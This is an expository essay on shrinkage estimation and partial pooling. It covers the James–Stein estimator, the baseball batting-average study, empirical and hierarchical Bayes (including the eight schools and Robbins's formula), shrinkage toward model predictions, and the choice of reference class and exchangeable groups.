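The James–Stein formula has an obvious defect. If $S$ is less than $(k-2)\sigma^2$, the weight is negative and every estimate has the opposite sign to its observation. With ten quantities and $S=4\sigma^2$, the weight is −1, so an observation of 0.5 becomes an estimate of −0.5. When all ten true values are zero, the weight is negative about 37% of the time. The *positive-part* version replaces a negative weight with zero, which lowers the risk in that case from $2\sigma^2$ to about $1.26\sigma^2$. It dominates the original for all true values, so the James–Stein estimator is inadmissible. The positive-part version is also inadmissible, but Vassend and colleagues defend using such simple rules because the known improvements on James–Stein are small.

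Zero is not special either. The theorem holds for any target fixed in advance, if the forecaster measures each observation from that target. When the quantities are comparable, a natural choice is their own average, $\bar x$, often called the grand mean. The statistician Dennis Lindley suggested this version:

$$\hat\theta_i=\bar x+\left(1-\frac{(k-3)\sigma^2}{V}\right)(x_i-\bar x),\qquad V=\sum_{j=1}^k(x_j-\bar x)^2.$$

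Estimating the target from the data changes $k-2$ to $k-3$, so the guarantee holds only for four or more quantities. This method is partial pooling, with the average of all the groups as the general estimate.

Vassend and colleagues explain this version with an argument from the statistician Stephen Stigler. Each quantity is a point on a chart, with its observation on the horizontal axis and its true value on the vertical. Taking observations at face value means estimating the true values from a 45-degree line. That line is best for predicting observations from true values, but the forecaster has to predict true values from observations. The best line for that is flatter, because extreme observations are usually partly due to luck. Shrinkage estimates this flatter line. With only two quantities, both lines pass through both points, so shrinkage gains nothing. The chart explains the threshold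 only loosely, because the lines already differ with three points, while shrinkage is guaranteed to help only with four or more.

Shrinkage can increase the expected error if the forecaster chooses the target after seeing the data. Perlman and Chaudhuri (2012) illustrate this in *Reversing the Stein Effect* with a story about the starship *Enterprise*, whose crew want to send a probe toward a space station at an unknown location. They know their own position, which is a noisy measurement of the station's, and a junior officer proposes shrinking it toward a crew member's home planet. According to the theorem, any planet can serve as the target. But the 400 crew members' home planets are scattered evenly around the ship. If the captain draws one at random, the estimate is on average the ship's own position, but with extra scatter, so its expected error is higher than if the crew had used the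 ship's position unchanged.

Perlman and Chaudhuri conclude that shrinkage without reliable prior information is likely to reduce accuracy, but their example shows only that it can do so when the target moves with the observations and so brings their noise back in. A target fixed before the data arrive cannot raise the expected total error, however poor the choice. Nor can the grand mean of four or more quantities, although it is calculated from the data.

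### The baseball study

Statisticians were slow to use Stein's result. John Tukey said at a 1972 meeting that the gains in practice would not exceed ten per cent. Efron and Morris answered in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (1975) with a test on baseball batting averages. A player's batting average is the share of official turns at bat, or at-bats, that end in a hit.

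Efron and Morris took 18 major league players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season and predicted each player's average for the rest of it. They chose 45 because it was enough for a normal curve to approximate the counts and still left most of the season to predict. They also wanted to include one exceptional hitter, Roberto Clemente, as a hard case. Clemente had 45 at-bats by 26 April, and the other 17 were all the players the *New York Times* listed with 45 on that date or on 3 May.

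They used each player's average over his remaining at-bats, which ranged in number from 70 to 586, as his true average. This average is also noisy, but they point out that the noise adds about equally to every method's error, so it makes the better method's advantage look smaller than it is.

The variance of a batting average depends on the player's true rate, so Efron and Morris first transformed the averages to a scale on which every variance is close to 1. They then shrank each transformed average toward the grand mean, giving the player's own average a weight of 0.21. A player who had hit .400 got a prediction of .290, and one who had hit .156 got .239.

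On the transformed scale, the total squared error was 17.56 for the players' own averages and 5.01 for the shrunken averages. In ordinary batting averages, the totals usually quoted are 0.077 and 0.022, although adding up the published three-decimal figures gives 0.075 for the first. The shrunken average was closer for 15 of the 18 players. Thurman Munson, for example, hit .178 at first and .316 afterwards, and his shrunken average of .244 missed by about half as much as his early average did.

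These players were a favourable group for shrinkage, since anyone who bats that often in the first weeks of a major league season is likely to be a regular player. Predicting the grand mean of .265 for every player would have given a total error of 0.024. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from replacing the separate averages with the grand mean, and only a little from keeping a fifth of the individual differences. The study is strong evidence that 45 at-bats are a poor basis for a prediction, but much weaker evidence that partial pooling beats full merging.

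Efron and Morris also used data on a disease in El Salvador and a computer simulation, and in all three examples shrinkage cut the squared error by more than half. They state that they considered no other examples for the paper, which is evidence against their having picked only favorable ones.

### Light, tea and hogs

The theorem applies just as well to unrelated quantities, such as the speed of light, the amount of tea a country drinks and the weight of hogs on a farm. *Stein's Paradox* (Wasserman, 2013) uses the mass of the moon, the price of coffee and the temperature in Rome. It is not surprising that baseball players can serve as evidence about one another, but it is harder to see why a measurement of hogs should change an estimate of the speed of light.

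In practice, shrinking toward zero hardly changes an estimate such as the speed of light. The theorem requires equal variances, so the researcher must first divide each measurement by its own standard error. Suppose an instrument measures light at 299,792 kilometres per second, with a standard error of one kilometre per second. In standard-error units, this measurement lies almost 300,000 from zero, and $S$ is at least about 90 billion. Shrinking toward zero lowers the estimated speed of light by at most about three millimetres per second, and the expected total error falls from 3 by no more than about one part in 270 billion.

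The researcher could cut the risk from 3 to nearly 2 by using a good guess for each of the three quantities as the target. But that gain would come from the guesses, which are separate pieces of information about light, tea and hogs. The measurements of all three only help to decide how far to trust the guesses as a set.

It is also hard to think of anyone who would benefit from reducing the total error here, since it adds an error in the speed of light to an error in the weight of hogs, each measured in its own standard errors. A hospital that predicts readmissions for hundreds of narrow classes would benefit, because its errors are all of one kind and it bears the consequences of all of them.

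Shrinkage can reduce the total error while making an individual estimate worse. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* reports a simulation with ten quantities, each measured with variance 1. Nine of the true values lay between −0.81 and 1.89, and the tenth was 4. Over 1,000 runs, shrinkage toward zero reduced the average total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13. The average squared error fell for each of the first nine quantities but rose from 1.08 to 2.04 for the tenth. According to Efron and Morris, the risk for one of $k$ quantities can grow to about $k/4$ times what it was. This happens when all the others lie on the target, so that the weight is low, and the remaining one lies about $\sqrt k$ standard errors away.

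Vassend and colleagues describe a further oddity, based on an example that Efron and Morris published in 1977. Suppose a researcher adds the share of foreign cars in a Chicago sample, 40%, to the 18 batting averages. The grand mean of the 19 figures is about 27%, so shrinkage lowers the estimate for foreign cars. But the researcher could equally have recorded the share of domestic cars, 60%, and shrinkage would have lowered that estimate too. If each estimate moved a fifth of the way toward the grand mean, the results would be 37% foreign and 53% domestic, which add up to only 90% even though every car is one or the other.

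Each version has the guarantee, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one. The same choice arises with the players, since a forecaster may enter some by their rate of hits and others by their rate of failures. However, the size of the gain is very sensitive to this choice. With all 18 players entered by hits, the formula moves each average 79% of the way to the grand mean and reduces the risk by an estimated two-thirds. If nine of them are entered by failures, the figures cluster around .265 and .735, and the formula moves each one only about 6% of the way, reducing the risk by an estimated 5%. Most of the gain therefore depends on the forecaster already knowing something about which quantities are alike, in this case that hit rates belong with hit rates.

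### What philosophers have made of it

One conclusion that Vassend and colleagues draw from Stein's theorem concerns the Akaike information criterion, which Cheng proposed for choosing a reference class. The criterion sometimes ranks a simple model known to be false above a complicated one known to be true, because the simple model varies less from sample to sample and predicts better. Sober has taken this as support for *instrumentalism* about the criterion, the view that its aim is accurate prediction and not truth. Shrinkage also accepts some bias in exchange for lower variance, so it might seem instrumentalist too.

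They argue that realists have to accept it too, because a realist wants to get as close as possible to the true values, and shrinkage gets closer in total. This seems right, and the case is simpler than they make it. Predicting $k$ new observations instead of the true values raises the expected squared error of every estimator by the same $k\sigma^2$, so realists and instrumentalists who agree on squared error will rank any two estimators in the same order.

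Shrinkage has the same motive as the Akaike criterion, but it blends two models instead of selecting one. For the baseball data, the criterion would compare a model with 18 separate averages to a model with a single average. The separate averages improve the fit by about 19 on the criterion's scale, but the penalty for their 17 extra parameters is 34, so the criterion would select the single average. That would have worked almost as well as shrinkage in 1970. If the early averages had been spread out enough to raise that improvement just past 34, the criterion would have selected the separate averages, unadjusted, while the grand-mean formula would have given them a weight of 0.56.

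Vassend and colleagues call their main thesis *holistic pragmatism*. Ms. Multi-Tasker wants to minimise her total error over three problems, while Mr. One-at-a-Timer wants to minimise his error on each. They have the same evidence, but according to Vassend and colleagues, she should shrink her estimates and he should not. If so, a good estimate depends on the goals of the person who makes it as well as on the data.

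Taking an observation at face value is admissible for a single quantity, but so is always answering 7, so Stein's theorem does not show that Mr. One-at-a-Timer should use that method. Even if he cares only about Thurman Munson, the records of 17 other major league players are evidence about what such players can do, and using them would have improved his prediction. Vassend and colleagues accept this near the end of their paper. They write that when the true values are close enough together, shrinkage lowers the error on each quantity or leaves it about the same, and everybody ought to use it.

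That leaves two situations in which goals could matter. If the quantities are unrelated and the target is a poor guess, as with the speed of light, the two characters hardly disagree. They do disagree if most of the quantities are alike and one is exceptional. A hospital that wants few errors overall should shrink all its rates, but a patient from the exceptional class may have good reason to object. Reichenbach defended applying frequencies to single cases by appealing to success over many predictions, so he would seem to side with the hospital.

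Vassend and colleagues also see a conflict with Bayesians who treat probabilities as degrees of belief. If such a Bayesian thinks three quantities are independent, the expected total loss splits into three separate sums. The best estimate of each quantity then does not depend on the others, yet Stein's theorem seems to be a reason to shrink all three estimates together.

The theorem compares shrinkage only with taking observations at face value, which a Bayesian with an informative prior would not do. Someone who expects hogs to weigh about 100 kilograms, give or take 30, will already move a noisy measurement toward 100. The theorem does not imply that the James–Stein estimator would do better than this by that person's own expectations. For a Bayesian, the face-value estimate is right only under a flat prior, which treats a hog of a million tonnes as no less plausible than one of 100 kilograms.

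## Learning how much to pool: empirical and hierarchical Bayes

The hospital assumed that the true rates of its narrow classes typically lie five points from the overall 10%, but it could have estimated that distance from its own records. In *empirical Bayes* methods, the forecaster estimates the prior distribution this way, from the whole collection of cases, and then uses it to update the estimate for each one.

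### Subtracting the noise

Suppose the hospital has 400 narrow classes with ten records each. As before, the variance of their observed rates combines real differences and sampling error:

$$\text{variance of the observed rates}=\tau^2+\sigma^2.$$

The hospital can calculate the left-hand side from its 400 rates, and it knows that $\sigma^2$ is about 90 squared percentage points. If the observed rates have a variance of 115, then $\tau^2$ is about $115-90=25$, and $\tau$ is about five percentage points. The hospital can therefore estimate how much the true rates differ without knowing any of them.

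The James–Stein estimator is an example of this procedure. Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, show the connection with the estimate

$$\hat\tau^2=\frac{S}{k-2}-\sigma^2,$$

where $S$ is again the sum of the $k$ squared distances from the target. The first term estimates the total variance, and the second removes the noise. With this value of $\tau^2$, the usual weight becomes

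$$w=\frac{\hat\tau^2}{\hat\tau^2+\sigma^2}=1-\frac{(k-2)\sigma^2}{S},$$

which is the James–Stein weight. The divisor is $k-2$ instead of $k$ because the weight depends on $1/S$. In the normal model the average of $(k-2)/S$ is exactly $1/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$, as *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* notes.

Other reasonable arguments lead to slightly different constants. James–Stein uses $k-3$ when the target is the grand mean. The online textbook chapter *Shrinkage and Empirical Bayes* derives $k-1$ by regressing true values on observations, and $k$ by choosing the prior that makes the observations most likely. The choice hardly matters with hundreds of groups, but for the 18 baseball players the three constants give a player's own average a weight of about 0.21, 0.10 or 0.05. The players' early averages were only slightly more spread out than luck alone would make them, so a small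 increase in the noise estimate removes most of that weight.

The estimate of $\tau$ does not need to be very accurate. For the hospital's classes of ten, the best weight gives an average squared error of 19.6. If the hospital thought $\tau$ was four points instead of five, the error would be 20.1, and if it thought $\tau$ was seven points, 21.7. Moderate mistakes add little error because the error curve is flat near its minimum. The James–Stein estimator's expected error exceeds that of a forecaster who knows $\tau^2$ by a fraction $2\sigma^2/(k\tau^2)$. With ten groups and $\sigma^2 = \tau^2$, the difference is 20%.

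In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) applied the subtraction to people who rate the answers of AI systems. Developers use such ratings to train a reward model, a program that scores new answers, and they usually convert its scores to ratings in the same way for everybody. But some people give higher ratings than others, and some use more of the scale. Raj fitted a separate line from scores to ratings for each of 1,394 raters, then shrank each line's slope and starting level toward the population values. For new ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, the typical error was 25.52 points with one line for everybody, 23.73 with separate lines and 23.33 with partial pooling.

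In the baseball study, nearly all the improvement came from merging the players, while here most of it came from separating the raters. The same method suited both cases because it estimated from the data how much the individuals differed. Partial pooling also beat separate lines for 77% of the raters, so its small additional gain was fairly widespread.

### Robbins's formula for counts

The name "empirical Bayes" comes from Robbins's 1956 paper, *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics*. Robbins showed that for some kinds of data, a forecaster can calculate the posterior mean without estimating the prior or assuming a shape for it.

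The main example is the *Poisson distribution*, a standard model for counts of rare events such as accidents. If a driver's expected number of accidents a year is $\lambda$, the probability of exactly $x$ accidents is $p(x\mid\lambda)=e^{-\lambda}\lambda^x/x!$. Multiplying this by $\lambda$ raises the power by one, and so

$$\lambda\,p(x\mid\lambda)=(x+1)\,p(x+1\mid\lambda).$$

Now average both sides over all drivers, whose values of $\lambda$ differ in some unknown way. Let $f(x)$ be the share of drivers who have $x$ accidents. The right-hand side becomes $(x+1)f(x+1)$. By Bayes' theorem, the left-hand side is $f(x)$ times the average $\lambda$ of the drivers who had $x$ accidents. Dividing by $f(x)$ gives Robbins's formula:

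$$E[\lambda\mid x]=(x+1)\,\frac{f(x+1)}{f(x)}.$$

Both shares are visible in the data. Suppose an insurer has the following records for 1,000 drivers, who had 420 accidents between them:

| Accidents last year | Drivers | Robbins's estimate for next year | Blend with the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 210 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 66 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 18 | 1.33 | 1.05 |
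| 4 | 6 | 0 | 1.29 |

For a driver with no accidents, the estimate is $1\times210/700=0.30$, whereas using only that driver's record would give zero. For a driver with three accidents, the estimate is $4\times6/18=1.33$, less than half the observed count, because many of these drivers were unlucky.

The last estimate is absurd because the formula predicts no accidents for the drivers with the worst records, simply because nobody had five. The formula uses only two neighbouring counts at a time, and the counts at the end of the table are very small. A forecaster can smooth the counts first or assume a simple shape for the prior.

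The estimates in the last column of the table use the second approach, blending each driver's count with the overall average of 0.42. A Poisson count's variance equals its mean, so the average sampling variance is 0.42. The observed counts have a variance of 0.556, which leaves 0.136 for $\tau^2$ and gives a specific weight of 0.24. The blended estimates are close to Robbins's where there are many drivers and are still sensible where there are few.

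Robbins works out a case in which the expected counts follow a gamma distribution, a common choice for positive quantities, with a mean of 10 and a variance of 1. The best estimate from an observed count $x$ is $(x+100)/11$, which gives $x$ a weight of 1/11. Its mean squared error is 1/11 of the error from using $x$ itself as the estimate.

A similar formula applies to measurements with normal errors. If $f$ is now the smooth curve that describes the distribution of all the observations, the posterior mean is

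$$x+\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{dx}\log f(x).$$

Robbins credits the statistician M. C. K. Tweedie with the example behind the formula. It moves each observation in the direction where observations become more common. When $f$ is a bell curve with variance $\tau^2+\sigma^2$, the result is the familiar weighted average. When $f$ has several peaks, the formula can move an observation toward a nearby cluster instead of the overall mean.

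Efron (2019), in *Bayes, Oracle Bayes and Empirical Bayes*, tests how well empirical Bayes works on 1,500 simulated quantities. The true values form two clusters, with 500 between −1.7 and −0.7 and 1,000 between 0.7 and 2.7, and each observation has a variance of 1. Taking the observations at face value gives an average squared error of 1. Someone who knew all the true values, but not which observation belonged to each, could reduce the error to 0.563. An empirical Bayes method that estimated the prior from the 1,500 observations reached 0.571. If the true values are spread evenly within each cluster, shrinking every observation toward the grand mean by the same proportion would give about 0.68, so learning the prior's shape as well as its variance helped reduce the error. Efron expects the empirical Bayes error to rise to about 0.64 with only 150 quantities.

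### Eight schools

The subtraction becomes unreliable when there are few groups. In 1981 the statistician Donald Rubin analysed the results of coaching programmes for the verbal part of the SAT, an American college admission test scored from 200 to 800. Eight high schools had each run a separate experiment. The table gives each school's estimated gain in points and its standard error, followed by the partially pooled estimates for four values of $\tau$:

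| School | Estimated gain | Standard error | $\tau=0$ | $\tau=5$ | $\tau=10$ | $\tau=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 15 | 7.7 | 9.9 | 14.2 | 21.0 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 7.7 | 7.9 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| C | −3 | 16 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| D | 7 | 11 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.6 | 7.3 |
| E | −1 | 9 | 7.7 | 5.8 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| F | 1 | 11 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| G | 18 | 10 | 7.7 | 9.9 | 13.1 | 16.1 |
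| H | 12 | 18 | 7.7 | 8.1 | 9.0 | 10.4 |

School A has an observed gain of 28 points and a sampling variance of $15^2=225$. If $\tau=5$, then $\tau^2=25$ and the school's specific weight is $25/250=0.1$. The general estimate is the average gain across the schools, weighting each in proportion to $1/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$, which gives 7.9. School A's blended estimate is therefore $0.1\times28+0.9\times7.9=9.9$. School G gets the same estimate, although its observed gain was ten points lower, because its smaller standard error doubles its specific weight.

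The estimate for school A ranges from 7.7 to 21 depending on $\tau$. The observed gains have a variance of 109, and their average sampling variance is 166. Subtracting the second from the first gives −57 as the estimate of $\tau^2$. A variance can't be negative, so the usual practice is to set $\tau^2$ to zero. Every school then gets the same estimate of 7.7, even though nobody would have expected coaching to work equally well in all eight schools.

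Estimates of zero are common with so few groups. Suppose eight groups have equal sampling variances and their true values vary as much as the sampling errors, so that $\tau=\sigma$. The subtraction still gives zero or less about 16% of the time. If $\tau$ is half of $\sigma$, this happens about 41% of the time. With 50 groups, the figures fall to about 0.1% and 16%. An estimate of zero from eight schools is therefore weak evidence that the schools are alike.

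A *hierarchical model* treats $\tau$ as one more unknown. The schools' true gains come from a distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and both parameters have prior distributions. The forecaster works out how plausible each value of $\tau$ is given the eight results, estimates each school's gain under each value, and then averages each school's estimates, weighting them by the plausibility of the corresponding $\tau$.

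With priors that treat all values of $\mu$ and $\tau$ as equally plausible, the most plausible value of $\tau$ given the data is zero. A value of 5 is about 80% as plausible as zero, 10 is 40% as plausible, and only values near 20 are clearly implausible, at about 5%. Averaging over all values of $\tau$ gives school A an estimated gain of about 11 points.

The larger change is in the uncertainty. If $\tau$ were known to be zero, all eight experiments would be measuring the same gain, and school A's estimate would have a standard deviation of about 4 points. In the hierarchical model the standard deviation is about 8, so the forecaster who put zero into the formula understated it by about half.

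The hierarchical model still requires judgement, because with eight groups the prior for $\tau$ affects the answer. If the forecaster rules out values of $\tau$ above 10, school A's estimate falls to 9.7. With hundreds of groups, the data would determine $\tau$ almost completely, and empirical and hierarchical Bayes would give nearly the same results.

A forecaster who prefers the simpler calculation can correct its uncertainty estimate instead. The usual formula for the variance of a shrunken estimate, $w\sigma^2$, falls to zero when $w$ does, as Dimmery, Bakshy and Sekhon (2019) point out in *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments*. An analyst using it would then report complete certainty when the groups look most alike. Their corrected formula adds one term for uncertainty in the grand mean and another for uncertainty in the spread of the groups. The second term grows with a group's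 distance from the grand mean, because an error in $w$ affects outlying groups most.

A similar correction in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* makes the interval about 1.6 times as long for Roberto Clemente, the best early hitter in the baseball data, but doesn't change it for a player who hit exactly the average. The correction comes close to a full hierarchical analysis. The chapter shows that a flat prior on the total variance $\tau^2+\sigma^2$ gives the same formula, although this prior is strictly impossible because it includes totals smaller than the sampling variance.

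Dimmery and colleagues tried their method on 17 experiments at Facebook, each comparing 3 to 72 versions of a message to users. They treated the measured effects as the truth and simulated smaller experiments with a fifth of the data. Shrinkage reduced the total squared error by about 15% on average and did not increase it in any experiment. With the corrected formula, the nominal 95% intervals contained the truth at least 90% of the time for nine in ten versions.

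### Classes within classes

Narrow classes are often nested inside broader ones. The patient in the hospital example belongs to the class of people of the same age with the same blood disorder. That class is part of the class of everybody with the disorder, which is part of the class of everybody who had the operation. A forecaster can start with the broadest class and use each class's estimate as the general estimate for the next narrower one.

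Suppose 100 patients of other ages had the disorder, and 16 of them returned. Suppose also that the rates for different disorders typically lie four points from the overall rate, and the rates for different ages typically lie three points from the rate for their disorder. Squared, these distances give variances of 16 and 9, which add up to the 25 that the hospital used before.

We first estimate the rate for the disorder as a whole. With 100 records, the sampling variance is 9, so the specific weight is $16/(16+9)=0.64$. The estimate is $0.64\times16\%+0.36\times10\%$, or 13.8%.

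This 13.8% is the general estimate for the patient's own age group. It is uncertain, however, and the uncertainty makes it a less reliable guide. In the normal model an estimate with specific weight $w$ has a remaining variance of $w\sigma^2$, here $0.64\times9=5.8$. The forecaster adds this to the variance between age groups. In general, if $m_1$ is the parent's estimate and $v_1$ its remaining variance, the child's estimate is

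$$m_2=w_2x_2+(1-w_2)m_1,\qquad w_2=\frac{\tau_2^2+v_1}{\tau_2^2+v_1+\sigma_2^2}.$$

For ten records, $w_2$ is $14.8/104.8$, or 0.14, and the estimate is $0.14\times20\%+0.86\times13.8\%$, or 14.7%. Without the middle class, the hospital's estimate was 12.2%. Multiplied out, the weights are now 14% for the patient's own age group, 55% for the other patients with the disorder, and 31% for everybody else.

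This recursion gives the exact posterior mean if the variances are known, the distributions are normal and each record enters at only one level. The 100 patients exclude the ten of the patient's own age because the forecaster would otherwise count the chance variation in those ten outcomes twice.

Engineers who built word-prediction programs faced the same choice. Before neural networks replaced them, speech recognisers that relied on word counts estimated the probability of the next word by counting which words had followed the previous few in a large collection of text. Using more of the preceding words gives a closer match to the current sentence but fewer examples to count. The word after "strong cup of", for example, is probably a drink, but the phrase may occur only a handful of times in the collection.

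Slava Katz of IBM published one solution, *back-off*, in 1987. The program uses the longest context with enough data, which is the narrowest-class rule applied to words. Frederick Jelinek and Robert Mercer, also at IBM, had introduced the alternative, *interpolation*, in 1980. It blends the estimates from contexts of every length, using weights that engineers choose by testing them on text they have set aside.

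Suppose "strong cup of" occurs four times, followed by "tea" three times and "coffee" once. The shorter context "cup of" occurs 1,000 times, followed by "coffee" in 50% of cases and "tea" in 30%. If a back-off program requires at least four occurrences to use the longer context, it gives "tea" a probability of about 75% and "coffee" about 25%, apart from a small share reserved for unseen words. If it requires five, it uses the shorter context and gives them 30% and 50%. An interpolating program might treat the shorter context as worth ten imaginary occurrences of the longer one. It would give "tea" a probability of $(3+3)/14$ and "coffee" $(1+5)/14$, or 43% each.

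In the late 1990s Stanley Chen and Joshua Goodman compared many versions of these methods. They found that interpolation predicted better than back-off for word sequences that had occurred only a few times. Back-off ignores the shorter contexts once it has seen a sequence, although they still help estimate how common that sequence really is.

### Shrinking toward a prediction

A forecaster often knows more about a case than which classes it belongs to. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives an example with kidney-function scores, which tend to fall with age, from 157 healthy volunteers. Only one volunteer was 55, so the narrowest class by age for a 55-year-old contains one person, whose score was −0.01. A straight line fitted to all the volunteers predicts −1.46 at that age. Most statisticians would use the line's prediction for a new 55-year-old who wants to donate a kidney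 but has not taken the test.

For the volunteer who did take the test, the forecaster can blend the score with the prediction. The method is the same as before, except that $S$ is now 503, the sum of the squared distances of the scores from the line. Estimating both the slope and the height of the line changes the constant to $k-4$, so if the sampling variance is 1, the specific weight is $1-153/503$, or 0.70. The blended estimate is −0.45.

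Robert Fay and Roger Herriot used this approach in 1979 to estimate incomes in small places from US census data. They shrank each place's own figure toward the value a linear regression predicted from other facts about the place. *Covariate-Powered Empirical Bayes Estimation* (Ignatiadis and Wager, 2019) extended the method to any predictive model, including those too complicated to write as a simple equation.

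They divide the cases into parts, fit the prediction program on some and use the rest to estimate $\tau^2$. The estimate is the average squared gap between the predictions and the observations, minus the sampling variance, or zero if the result is negative. A flexible program partly fits the noise in its training data, so its predictions would look too accurate if they were tested on the same data. They then swap the roles of the parts so that every case gets an estimate.

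Here $\tau^2$ measures how far the true values lie from the predictions, so it includes the program's errors. A poor program produces a large $\tau^2$, and the blend then relies mainly on each case's own data. Ignatiadis and Wager prove a version of Stein's theorem for this method. If the errors are normal with equal variances and each part has at least five cases, the blend has a lower expected total error than the separate observations, however bad the predictions are.

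They tested it on rates of non-violent crime in 2,118 American communities. For each community they drew a random sample the size of a small village and tried to recover the rate for the whole population. The mean squared errors, multiplied by a million, were:

| Method | Samples of 200 | Samples of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Community's own sample | 223.9 | 92.2 |
| Prediction from other facts about the community | 398.0 | 370.2 |
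| Own sample shrunk toward the grand mean | 184.2 | 85.6 |
| Own sample shrunk toward the prediction | 152.0 | 78.5 |

The predictions were by far the worst estimates on their own, but shrinking toward them gave better estimates than shrinking toward the grand mean, though for samples of 500 the advantage was within the margin of error. The same comparison on film ratings shows where the advantage comes from. Films that are both horror and science fiction tend to get low ratings. If such a film has only a few ratings, shrinking toward the grand mean usually raises its estimate, while shrinking toward a prediction that includes the genre usually lowers it.

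Li and Ignatiadis estimated the average star ratings of 200 food products on Amazon, each with about 200 to 900 reviews, after hiding the stars on 80% of the reviews. A language model predicted every review's rating from its text. They first used these predictions to correct each product's average visible rating. If the predictions were lower for the reviews with visible stars than for the others, the visible reviews were probably an unusually negative sample, so they raised the average. They then shrank the corrected average toward the average prediction for the hidden reviews.

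Because both steps use the same predictions, the errors of the two estimates are related. Li and Ignatiadis therefore include the average product of the errors when they choose how much to shrink. They used two versions of the language model, one of which had extra training on reviews of other products. The mean squared errors, multiplied by a thousand, were:

| Method | Without extra training | With extra training |
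|---|---|---|
| Visible ratings only | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| Predictions only | 41.3 | 3.9 |
| Corrected average | 10.6 | 6.3 |
| Corrected average, then shrunk | 8.5 | 3.3 |

Shrinkage nearly halved the error of the corrected average with the better predictor and cut it by a fifth with the worse one, even though the worse one's predictions were much less accurate by themselves than the visible ratings. With the better predictor, the final estimate was closer to the truth than the average of the visible ratings for 81% of products, compared with 71% with the worse one.

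## Which groups to pool, and how to treat exceptions

Partial pooling takes its general estimate from a collection of groups, which someone has to choose. The hospital shrank the rate for its ten patients with the blood disorder toward the rate for everybody who had the same operation. It could instead have used the rate for everybody of the patient's age, or for every patient in the country with a blood disorder. Each choice gives a different general estimate and a different $\tau$, so the reference class problem seems to return in the choice of which groups to pool.

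*Multitudinous outside views*, a forecaster's essay, makes the objection informally. Someone estimating the chance that Kim Jong Un will die soon could start from the death rate among 37-year-old North Korean men, the ages at which Kim's father, brother and grandfather died, or the death rate among dictators. If the last class is narrowed to dictators of small nuclear powers who know what happened to Gaddafi after he gave up his weapons programme, Kim is the only member. The essay concludes that every reference class depends on a model of what makes cases similar.

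In the comments on the essay, a reader proposes weighting the candidate classes. The essayist replies that a good model matters more than the weights, using Tesla's share price as an example. Other companies' share prices are useless for predicting Tesla's, but if share prices move roughly at random, a forecaster can usefully compare how much they fluctuate. Choosing which companies to pool therefore includes choosing what to compare.

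### Exchangeability

Statisticians call the required judgement *exchangeability*. Groups are exchangeable if the forecaster has no reason, before seeing their data, to treat them differently. Mathematically, shuffling the labels does not change the forecaster's joint probability distribution for the true values $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$.

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that if the forecaster would regard any number of further groups as exchangeable too, the true values have the same joint distribution as if each were drawn independently from one common, unknown distribution, which is the hierarchical model. In Efron's account, this common distribution makes the other groups' data relevant to the group of interest.

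Whether groups are exchangeable depends on what the forecaster knows about them, so they need not be alike. The eight schools' coaching programmes could have had very different effects and still have been exchangeable for someone who knew the schools only as A to H. If school A's course lasted twice as long as the others, a forecaster who learned this would no longer treat the eight schools the same way.

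The usual remedy is to include the difference as a predictor and shrink each school's result toward the prediction for a course of its length. Then only the gaps between the schools' true gains and these predictions have to be exchangeable. Similarly, in the kidney example, the gaps between volunteers' scores and those predicted for their age may be exchangeable even though volunteers aged 25 and 75 are not.

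This helps the forecaster choose which groups to pool. A known difference that could matter belongs in the model, and groups that the forecaster can't tell apart belong together. Deciding which differences could matter still takes knowledge of the hospitals or schools themselves.

### How companions change an estimate

When Stein presented his new estimator, George Barnard asked why statisticians should not then pool all their estimation problems. Efron and Morris took up the question in 1973 in *Combining Possibly Related Estimation Problems*. They considered two sets of quantities and asked whether to shrink each set separately or merge them and shrink once. They found compromise estimators that are usually preferable to either option.

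Efron (2008), in *Simultaneous inference*, shows how pooling can go wrong, using brain scans that compared six dyslexic children with six others at 15,443 locations. He used a standard test designed so that no more than about a tenth of the locations it flags are false alarms. Applied to the whole brain, it flagged 198 locations, nine of them in the back half. When Efron tested the halves separately, it flagged none in the back and 281 in the front. The pooled test had been too lenient for the back half and too strict for the front.

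Efron's result changed again when he divided the brain further. Most of the 198 locations lay in a band toward the front where all the values were somewhat high, perhaps because of a fault in the scanner. He analysed the 1,956 locations around the peak of this band separately, judging each against what was typical there, and found none that were unusual.

Efron returned to these scans in 2019 to estimate the difference at a single location. Its measured value was 3.0 standard errors. Subtracting the typical value for locations at the same distance from the back of the brain left 2.3. Efron then estimated the true value of this remainder five times, with different companions:

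| Companions | Locations used | Estimate | Chance that the true value exceeds 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 15,443 | 0.56 | 4% |
| Within 20 units of distance | 10,462 | 0.74 | 5% |
| Within 10 units | 5,249 | 1.15 | 11% |
| Within 5 units | 2,401 | 1.40 | 19% |
| Same distance only | 186 | 1.32 | 20% |

The largest estimate is two and a half times the smallest, even though the data for the location itself were the same each time. The closest companions are presumably the most relevant, but there are so few of them that the last estimate's standard error is more than three times the first's. Including a known difference as a predictor did not solve the problem here. Efron had already adjusted the typical value at each distance, but the spread still varied. He concludes that the choice of companions is partly a scientific question, which neuroscientists may or may not be able to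 answer.

Mukhopadhyay and Wang (2020), in *On The Problem of Relevance in Statistical Inference*, call this conflict the relevance paradox. They quote Efron's remark that nobody can defend pooling "all the cases that show up together on my desk", although it is hard to state a better rule. In their simulated example, 3,565 measurements have a standard deviation that grows steadily with a known characteristic, from about 0.7 to 4. Fifteen real effects of size 4.49 lie where the spread is smallest, about six standard deviations from zero. Where the spread is largest, the same value would be barely more than one standard deviation from zero. A method that pooled everything missed 12 of the 15 effects and flagged 229 measurements that were only noise.

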